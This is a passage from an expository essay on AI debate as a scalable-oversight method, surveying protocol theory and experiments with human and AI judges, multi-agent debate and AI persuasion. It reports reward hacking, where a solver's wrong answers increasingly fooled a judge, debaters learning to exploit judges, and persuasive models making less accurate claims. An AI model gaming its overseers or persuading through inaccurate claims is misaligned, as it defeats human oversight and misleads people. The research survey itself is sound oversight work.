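Alice's total includes an extra prime, so her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong. Bob can choose that half, have her split it again, and repeat until there is one number left for the judge to test. If she had told the truth, he would have had no wrong count to challenge. Each step halves the range, so a claim about a billion numbers takes only about 30 steps.

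Irving and colleagues generalise this with ideas from computer science. A judge working alone can settle only questions they can answer in a feasible time, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one AI system offers a proof, the judge can also settle questions whose proofs they can check in a feasible time. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle any question that a computer could answer with a feasible amount of memory, however long it took. This class, PSPACE, includes finding the best move in a board game of limited length. A novice who can't judge a champion's move can still count the score after two champions have played the game out.

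The result is only an analogy for real debates, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. The judge also needs some evidence that neither side can fake. If two debaters disagree about how a coin landed and nobody shows the judge the coin, more argument won't help the judge decide who is right.

### When nobody can find the false step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar debate about computer code. A reviewer claims that one function gives the wrong result. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes the step that uses a library, which is code written by someone else. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. The judge only has to check whether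 the versions match.

The reviewer could win that debate because he knew where the mistake was. But suppose Alice claims that a bridge is safe because each of its 1,000 parts is sound. Both she and Bob know that one part is faulty, though neither can work out which. Bob has to choose one part to challenge, and his chance of choosing the faulty one is 1 in 1,000. If he misses it, the judge sees a sound part and Alice wins, even though her claim is false.

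In the obfuscated-arguments problem, a dishonest debater can easily split a claim into pieces that are too hard for an honest opponent to check. Barnes ran into this problem in 2020 in experiments where people debated physics questions. One earlier solution requires one debater to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge, but this gives up the main advantage of debate, that the judge needs to see only a small part of the argument.

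Brown-Cohen and colleagues change Bob's job instead. Alice, now the "prover", still splits her claim into pieces, but Bob, the "estimator", only gives the probability that each piece is true. Alice then has to pick one of his estimates and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that piece. Bob wins if she can't find a mistake in his estimates.

In the bridge example, Bob can say that each part is sound with probability 0.999. Over 1,000 parts, that means one faulty part on average, so Alice hasn't shown that the bridge is safe. If she picks a part and argues that 0.999 is too low, she will nearly always be right, but only by 0.001. One time in 1,000 she will be wrong by 0.999, so on average she gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using not much more computing power than Alice, can always produce estimates that she can't tell from the truth.

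The drawback is that Bob could give the same estimates if all 1,000 parts were sound, and Alice could then correct each estimate by only 0.001. To win, an honest prover needs a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its steps. Suppose the bridge will stand as long as 900 parts are sound. With one faulty part on average, the chance of more than 100 faulty parts is below 1%, even if faults tend to occur together, so Bob's small doubts no longer affect the conclusion that the bridge will stand.

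The guarantee for honest provers therefore assumes that they can find at least one stable argument and settle each of its pieces. It also assumes that the right answer has a proof that someone could check with the help of human judgement. If every argument for a true claim is unstable, the procedure rejects the claim. Rejecting true claims is safer than accepting false ones, but a system trained this way might learn to withhold true answers that it can support only with long, delicate arguments. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated its main theorem. Three of the co-authors later found and corrected the mistake.

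### Debates about a text the judge can't see

Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested short debates on difficult questions about stories. The judges had only a short time to look at the story, and reading one or two rounds of argument did not make them more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) studied debates in which only the debaters could see the text, and they could quote from it. The judges in this study did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong.

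Khan and colleagues (2024) found that AI debaters could also help judges answer more accurately, and that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models on similar debates, having them defend the wrong answer half the time, and judges' accuracy again improved.

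Judges who couldn't read the source text may have gained from debate mainly because the debaters showed them passages from it. When Zachary Kenton and others tested debate in 2024 on tasks with no hidden text, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. The harder test is therefore whether debate helps a judge who already has the evidence but can't work out what it means.

### What each comparison rules out

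A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without a baseline. Researchers have used several, and each rules out a different explanation for an apparent gain.

| Comparison | What the judge has | What a gain over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | Only the question and the possible answers | That the judge already knew the answer |
| Consultancy | One AI system arguing for an answer that the researchers assigned | That any expert argument would have helped as much |
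| Open consultancy | One AI system defending an answer it chose itself | That debate won only because the researchers made the single expert defend wrong answers |
| Double consultancy | Two AI systems arguing separately, without replying to each other | That the gain came from having a second expert |
| Opening statements only | Each side's first statement | That the later replies added nothing |

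Ordinary consultancy is easy to beat because a judge who always believes the consultant is right only 50% of the time if the researchers assign the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, a judge who always believes a consultant who picks the right answer 80% of the time is also right 80% of the time. Debate can therefore look much better than ordinary consultancy but no better than open consultancy, even if the debaters argue equally well in both comparisons.

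### Human judges gained, and AI judges varied

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges without using a hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued over three rounds, one for each statement. The 507 human participants, divided among five versions of the experiment, said before and after which statement they believed.

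When people answered the same question before and after reading a debate, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the judges became more confident. Without the initial answers, the final score of 57.6% could have reflected what people already knew.

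The gain is probably real but smaller than it looks. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the debate group started below chance. If some of its members were guessing, guessing again would have moved the group towards 50%. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by about 9 percentage points, which is not much with roughly 100 people in each version. However, people in another version also read a debate alone before discussing it, and they improved from 52% to 63%. That gain was not significant after correcting for the number of tests, but it was in the same direction and started near chance.

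Those people then discussed the debate in groups of two to four, and their accuracy stayed at about 62%. When Carro and colleagues instead combined individual judgements into groups and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. As with the World Cup question, combining answers worked at least as well as discussion.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts from their training, which left little for a debate to add. The smallest ones may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the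 debaters, but not by too much. The human judges don't fit this idea well, because they benefited even though the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the largest.

### Opposition or a second opinion

A more specific explanation is that a critic helps only if it has knowledge the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of a model proposed a solution, and a second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was correct. Neither copy had to defend an answer it had not chosen.

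Each judge's score was the average of how well it identified correct solutions and how well it identified wrong ones. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves all 100 is right 80% of the time but scores only about 44 out of 100, because it never catches a mistake.

Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points over open consultancy in three of the five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but debate helped only in the three where that model, as critic, was also better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

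The judge also had to check what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. It had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of them when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one, tending to summarise the criticism instead. Both problems occurred in the same two pairings, which were also among the less capable ones, so five pairings are too few to tell which problem mattered more.

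These gains seem to come more from an independent check than from a contest. Removing the replies made no measurable difference, since almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. The critic was also free to agree, so it resembled a neutral reviewer more than an opposing lawyer. On the programming problems, a second consultant who only defended a solution did not help as much as a critic, which suggests that the gains didn't come from the extra computing power.

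Two experts might do even better by trying to settle their disagreement together. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a joint search for the answer, using difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models had disagreed and one was correct. In the debates, each model had to defend its answer for five rounds. In the joint search, each model looked for the exact point of disagreement and could then keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model made the final choice.

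| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Joint search for the disagreement | 62.1% |
| (The stronger consultant's own answers) | 64.6% |

The debates made judges no more accurate than simply seeing the two answers did, and less accurate than two separate explanations did. Judges did much better with debates than with no help, but that comparison is misleading because one of the two answers was always correct, and a judge choosing between them at random would have been right 50% of the time.

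The joint search also did slightly worse than always trusting the stronger consultant. It left the judge with little to decide, because the consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases and the judge almost always accepted their answer. So in roughly a third or more of the cases, the consultants must have settled on the wrong answer even though one had started with the right one.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are basically honest. If one tried to deceive the judge, the joint search could turn its lie into a consensus, while an opponent in a debate would at least keep the other answer in front of the judge. The advantage of the joint search also depended on weak judges. With one pair of consultants, debate did about 3 or 4 points better when the judges were stronger, apparently because strong judges can learn something from the conflict that weak ones can't.

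### Training with a critic

Most of these experiments tested models that were already trained, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. A critic that has little effect on any one verdict might still affect what a model learns from thousands of them.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve competition mathematics problems using RLAIF, a method in which another AI model supplies the ratings. The judge was a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. In one version the judge saw only the solution, while in the other it also saw a criticism, and its votes determined how the solver and the critic split the reward. If six of its eight votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, not in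 training.

When the solver trained alone, the judge approved more and more of its solutions even as fewer of them were correct. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap, or about 45%.

Two points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy didn't fall afterwards. Debate is needed only when there is no answer key, and without one a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there. A method that stays near its peak is therefore much more useful than one that reaches a similar peak and then declines.

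Trained debaters may also learn to exploit the judge's errors. The critic soon won on almost every problem when its criticisms had no length limit, so the researchers limited them to between 50 and 150 words. This kept the game balanced, but it may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate while the judge became less reliable, so the benefit seems to depend on how the game is set up.

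A reply from the solver made no difference with the normal judge but helped when the researchers weakened the judge by limiting how much it could reason. This differs from what Elasky and colleagues found, perhaps because replies matter more during training or to a judge that can't check the mathematics on its own. It is not yet clear whether any of this applies to subjects without clear answers, where a judge can't settle a dispute by calculation.

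### Arguing for what the model believes

Debaters in these experiments often have to defend an assigned side. If a model believes a false answer, the copy defending the true answer is arguing against its own belief, and the copy defending the false one is not lying in the usual sense.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether it matters if a debater believes the side it argues. They asked four models 300 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, and dropped any question on which a model changed its answer when the wording changed. They treated the answers to the remaining 145 as the models' beliefs. The models then debated both sides of these questions, with another model as judge.

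All four debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told who had written them, it rated those *against* the writer's belief as clearer and more relevant. A judge who rewards well-made arguments could therefore favour the side the debater thinks is wrong.

The judge's own opinions may explain the first result, so it doesn't establish that lying is harder than telling the truth. When the same question came up repeatedly with different debaters, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time. If it shared most of the debaters' beliefs, the believed side would have won more often even with equally good arguments. The arguments also differed, whereas sincere and appointed dissenters in Nemeth's committees used the same words, so argument quality couldn't explain the results there. The questions had no right answers,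 so the experiment can't show whether debaters' belief in their side helps a judge find the truth.

The second speaker usually had an advantage in debates where it could read the first speaker's statement before replying, like the side that spoke last in the tavern brawl experiment. Having both speakers give their statements simultaneously avoids this problem.

Training can also override a debater's instructions. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution. By the end of training, both groups attacked correct and incorrect solutions alike, because they received no reward for agreeing with the solver.

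### Two copies of one model

In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges read debates between two copies of one model, and Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both solver and critic. Copies are more evenly matched than human opponents usually are, because they have the same skill and knowledge. Their roles can still be unequal, which is why word limits are needed.

Copies of the same model don't normally disagree, so someone has to assign them sides. Debaters with assigned sides can still expose weak arguments, but the one defending what the model believes may have an advantage. That advantage helps the judge if the belief is correct and misleads the judge otherwise.

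Shared gaps in knowledge are a more serious problem. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 60 because of careless slips and 40 because it learned something false. A copy that notices 80% of the slips but none of the false beliefs will catch 48 of the mistakes, while a different model that notices 80% of both will catch 80. With the copy, the judge hears no objection to the mistakes that come from false beliefs, even if the rules strongly reward objections. Copies are still useful against slips. The models that Elasky and colleagues tested solved 60–74% of the problems alone, but judged 76–91% of solutions correctly when checking.

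The subject, more than the debaters, determines whether the judge can check the evidence. A judge can test a number, run code or look up a quotation, but the people who read about supersonic aircraft had to rely on what the debaters told them. Recognising the better argument depends on the judge's own ability, which a copy of the debater can't supply.

Using two different models makes real disagreement more likely, but the models may be unevenly matched. When Jiang and colleagues' consultants disagreed on a question, the stronger model was right about 65% of the time and the weaker one about 35%.

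## Language models persuading one another and persuading people

In AI debate a judge makes the decision, but developers also use a procedure called multi-agent debate, in which language models discuss a question among themselves and then vote. Each model first answers alone and gives its reasons, then reads the others' answers and reasons and answers again. After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's.

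Despite the name, the models usually have no side to defend. A common instruction is to treat the other models' reasoning as "additional advice". The procedure is therefore closer to the discussions at the French science festival than to a trial, and the obvious baseline is a vote without discussion.

### What a vote achieves without discussion

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved a theorem about language models that count one another's answers without weighing the reasons behind them. The mathematics closely resembles that of drawing balls from an urn.

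1. Each model has an urn with 6 white balls for the right answer and 4 black balls for the wrong one. To answer, it draws a ball and puts it back, so it is right with probability 0.6.
2. Each model then sees all three answers, including its own, and adds a ball of the matching colour for each.
3. On average, 1.8 of the three answers are right, so the urn now holds an average of 7.8 white balls out of 13, which is 0.6 again.

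In a single debate, the share of white balls rises to about 0.69 if all three models answered correctly and falls to about 0.46 if all three were wrong. But the average over many debates stays at 0.6, however many rounds the models talk for. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

A vote before any discussion is right with probability 0.648, by the same calculation as for Condorcet's voters. The whole gain over a single model comes from counting three independent answers, and discussion can reduce it. After one round with the urns, a vote is right with probability about 0.646. If the models instead kept copying one another's answers at random until they all agreed, the group would be right with probability 0.6, the same as a single model.

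The theorem shows what follows if models don't tell good reasons from bad, not that they are unable to. If right answers came with better reasons, each model might add two white balls for every right answer and one black ball for every wrong one. The average share of white balls would then rise from 0.60 to about 0.64 in one round.

Choi and colleagues compared voting with several forms of debate on seven sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to medicine. Each group had five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba or Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. The table shows average accuracy.

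| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five copies, best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Five copies, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Comparing debate only with a single model makes it look effective. Debate did slightly better than voting on some subjects, including medicine for Qwen. But on arithmetic, a vote of five Qwen copies was right 99% of the time before discussion and only 67% after five rounds, which is worse than the 81% that one copy achieves alone. The theorem does not predict so large a fall, so the models must have been pushing one another toward wrong answers.

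The researchers also tried to steer the debate towards correct answers. When they froze each correct answer as soon as a model gave it, Qwen's average accuracy reached about 83%, but this method requires an answer key. In a version that needs no key, a model kept its answer if it matched the majority. Accuracy was then about 76%, which was better than ordinary debate but no better than the simple vote.

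### When models give way

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) gave three kinds of question to ten groups of three models drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Some groups combined different models, and these might gain more from discussion because copies of one model have little new information to offer each other. A vote on the first answers was more accurate than a vote after two rounds of discussion in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions, though many of the differences were small enough to be chance. Discussion lowered accuracy by at most 12 percentage points.

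Discussion sometimes helped when weaker models would have outvoted a stronger one. It raised the score of the group with one model of each kind from 57.8% to 63.4% on a test of general knowledge. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% on that test, so the group would have done far better by using its best member's answers. In a group of GPT-4o-mini and two copies of Mistral, the weakest model, discussion lowered the score on the same test.

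Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. This doesn't prove that they judged the arguments badly, because a group that starts out mostly right has more right answers that can change. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and models abandon 10% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. They lose 8 right answers and correct at most 6 wrong ones, even though they are three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one.

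There is better evidence that the models were deferring to each other. Wynn and colleagues found that a model was most likely to abandon a right answer when none of the others agreed with it. Promising the models a payoff for each correct answer didn't significantly reduce this. Some deference is reasonable, since a model that disagrees with two equally good ones is probably mistaken. But a vote is useful because its answers are independent, and deference removes that independence.

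Discussion produced much better results in Wu, Li and Li (2025), *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* They used puzzles in which each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The models had to work out each character's type from the characters' statements. They discussed one character at a time and could revise their answer after each discussion. The share of puzzles that groups solved rose from 17% to 69% for puzzles with four characters, and from 3% to 36% for puzzles with eight.

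A separate model broke ties in the final vote, which may explain part of this gain. The tie-breaker can't explain why the individual models also improved, from 35% to 77% on the four-character puzzles, but extra work might. Wu and colleagues varied six factors, but not whether a model worked with others, so it isn't clear how much the models would have gained by going through each puzzle again alone.

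These puzzles are demonstrable questions. A model that calls Rachel a knave can test the claim against what everyone else said, and a contradiction would show that it is false. By contrast, Wynn and colleagues included a common-sense question about what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing. The options include "wearing out", "falling apart" and "disintegrating", and it is hard to see what argument could prove one of these right. But the results on arithmetic show that a demonstrable question isn't enough. The models also have to be able to check the answer, and then trust the result over the majority.

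Models differ greatly in how often they abandon a wrong majority view. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4% of the time when it belonged to a majority that was wrong about a character, and GPT-5-mini did so 30.0% of the time, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one of its groups. Such reversals were rare, but Wu and colleagues found that they were more strongly associated with solving the puzzle than any other change. Groups also did better when they started without a clear majority, just as the students choosing a pilot did better when they disagreed.

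People are more reliable on problems like these. When Swiss students discussed the Linda problem, every group that had a correct member settled on the correct answer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the psychologists chose problems on which arguments were likely to matter, while Wynn and colleagues tested small models now several generations old. The results for the stronger models in the puzzle experiment suggest that ability explains at least part of the difference.

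### Mistakes and opinions that models share

A group can't correct a mistake that all its members make, whether they vote or talk. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models judge whether solutions to problems were correct, given the reference answer. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. The best of all possible three-judge panels drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time.

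If three judges were each right 89% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 97% of the time. The judges must therefore have shared most of their mistakes, although they came from two different developers. Training on similar text may be the reason. Some of the apparent mistakes may also be errors in the scoring program, because if it marks a correct verdict as wrong, it will do so for every judge.

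Discussion made these judges worse in every arrangement tested. The best group of different models ended 3.3 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives models little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can easily spread to a model that had been right.

On questions of opinion, models seem to have the opposite problem and rarely change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) gave 50 such questions to groups of two or three models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. One asked whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Models told to be friendly said they strongly agreed with 71–96% of the messages they answered, compared with 10–19% for models told to be hostile. Yet the models ended with the option they had started with in at least 92% of cases.

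Qian then secretly told one model in a pair to oppose the other. The second model expressed disagreement far more often in return, but it changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the secret instruction. Human committees may discount a devil's advocate because they know she is playing a role, but that can't explain the small change here, because the second model didn't know about the instruction.

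A likelier reason is that the models had little to disagree about. With no instruction about tone, they already strongly agreed with most of the messages they received. Qian points out that models with the same prompt and similar knowledge seldom have new information to exchange, and suggests giving them different information or tools. The group would then resemble a committee with a hidden profile. Qian hasn't tested this idea. Because the questions had no right answers, the experiment also can't show whether the models should have changed their positions more often.

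### People who talk to a persuasive model

People usually hear a language model's arguments in private, with nobody arguing the other side. Even so, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can reply to each person's own reasons for a belief. The result fits Mercier's suggestion that people often resist a challenge because nobody is there to answer their objections. But AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, as it did in another study cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

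*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes a model persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A conversation changed opinions 41–52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the original effect remained.

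Giving the model personal information about its listeners added less than half a point on average in these experiments, although many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its message to each listener. Instructions mattered more. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and one told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own experiences both did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive.

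The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the most promising. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9.

The persuasive models made more factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. In a nine-minute conversation, that is about one claim every 22 seconds, too fast for anyone to check.

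### Champions and canvassers

The 2026 experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 listeners. The debaters included 4 world champions and 11 continental champions. The debaters chose the political positions that everyone would argue for, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved listeners' opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

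| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Effect on opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness could have been due to chance. Among listeners who initially disagreed, 48% came to agree with the AI's position, while the various groups of human debaters won over 24–34%.

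The AI seems to have outperformed the debaters because it wrote faster and made many more arguments. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI was therefore not reliably better at choosing or wording an argument.

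The AI was better at raising money as well as at changing opinions. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children. This is perhaps the most worrying result for anyone who hoped that people would be more careful when their own money was at stake.

These experiments don't show whether listeners ended up closer to the truth, because political positions have no agreed correct answers to check against. Listeners in the main comparisons also heard only one persuader, without the opposing reply that is supposed to protect them in adversarial argument.

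### When arguments cost almost nothing

In Froeb and Kobayashi's model of a trial, the side with the truth has an advantage because it finds helpful facts more easily. But a language model can write a false claim as quickly as a true one, so if nobody checks the claims, that side loses its advantage. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Suppose one speaker makes 8 claims, all true, and another makes 25, of which 5 are false. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, the second speaker gains about 5 points over the first.

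Listeners may also lose some of the signs they usually use to judge sincerity. If a resident spends an evening writing six pages against a new road, the council can infer that she cares about it, but it can't infer this if a machine wrote the pages in ten seconds. Reputation also helps listeners judge sincerity, because a newspaper caught lying may lose readers, whereas a campaign can replace an anonymous account the next day. How much listeners would lose in practice is uncertain. Hackenburg and colleagues set out to measure how persuasive AI is and why, not how far people rely on these signs.

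Unequal language models give one side an unfair advantage, as unequal lawyers do. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but given different training after the initial stage, moved opinions by 11.8 and 8.6 points. If two campaigns used them on the same voters, and one effect subtracted from the other, the campaign with the more persuasive version would gain about 3 points whatever the merits of its case. The effects of equally persuasive models would cancel out only if both models reached the same people.

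That gap may be cheap to close. With help in choosing its replies, the small Llama model became about as persuasive as the weaker version of GPT-4o, and many models of its size can run on a laptop. A poor campaign could come close to matching a rich one, and a defendant or a small charity could have a capable advocate for very little money. Machines could make the equality that Mill wanted between opposing sides easier than ever to arrange. But scammers can use the same method, and nobody in the conversation argues against them.

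Optimists can also point out that offering facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. This suggests that listeners respond to reasons more than to flattery or to messages designed for their personality, as Mercier would expect. But listeners may be responding to things that only look like reasons, and there may be too many of these for them to judge. Both views fit the evidence so far. To test them, researchers could have equally capable systems argue for the true and false answers to factual questions, with and without an opponent, and see which answers listeners believe a month later.

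In the meantime, institutions such as courts and councils can limit how much each side says and how fast, though nobody enforces such limits in a private chat. Limiting length and speed was enough to remove the AI's lead over coached debaters, and it would also give an opponent time to check each claim.

Even an honest and accurate system could make a group's decisions worse if everyone relied on it. In the Condorcet example, the majority of 101 independent voters was right about 98% of the time. Suppose those voters all ask the same chatbot, which is right 90% of the time, and believe its answer. Each voter is then much more likely to be right than before, but the majority is right only 90% of the time, and no voter disagrees when it is wrong.
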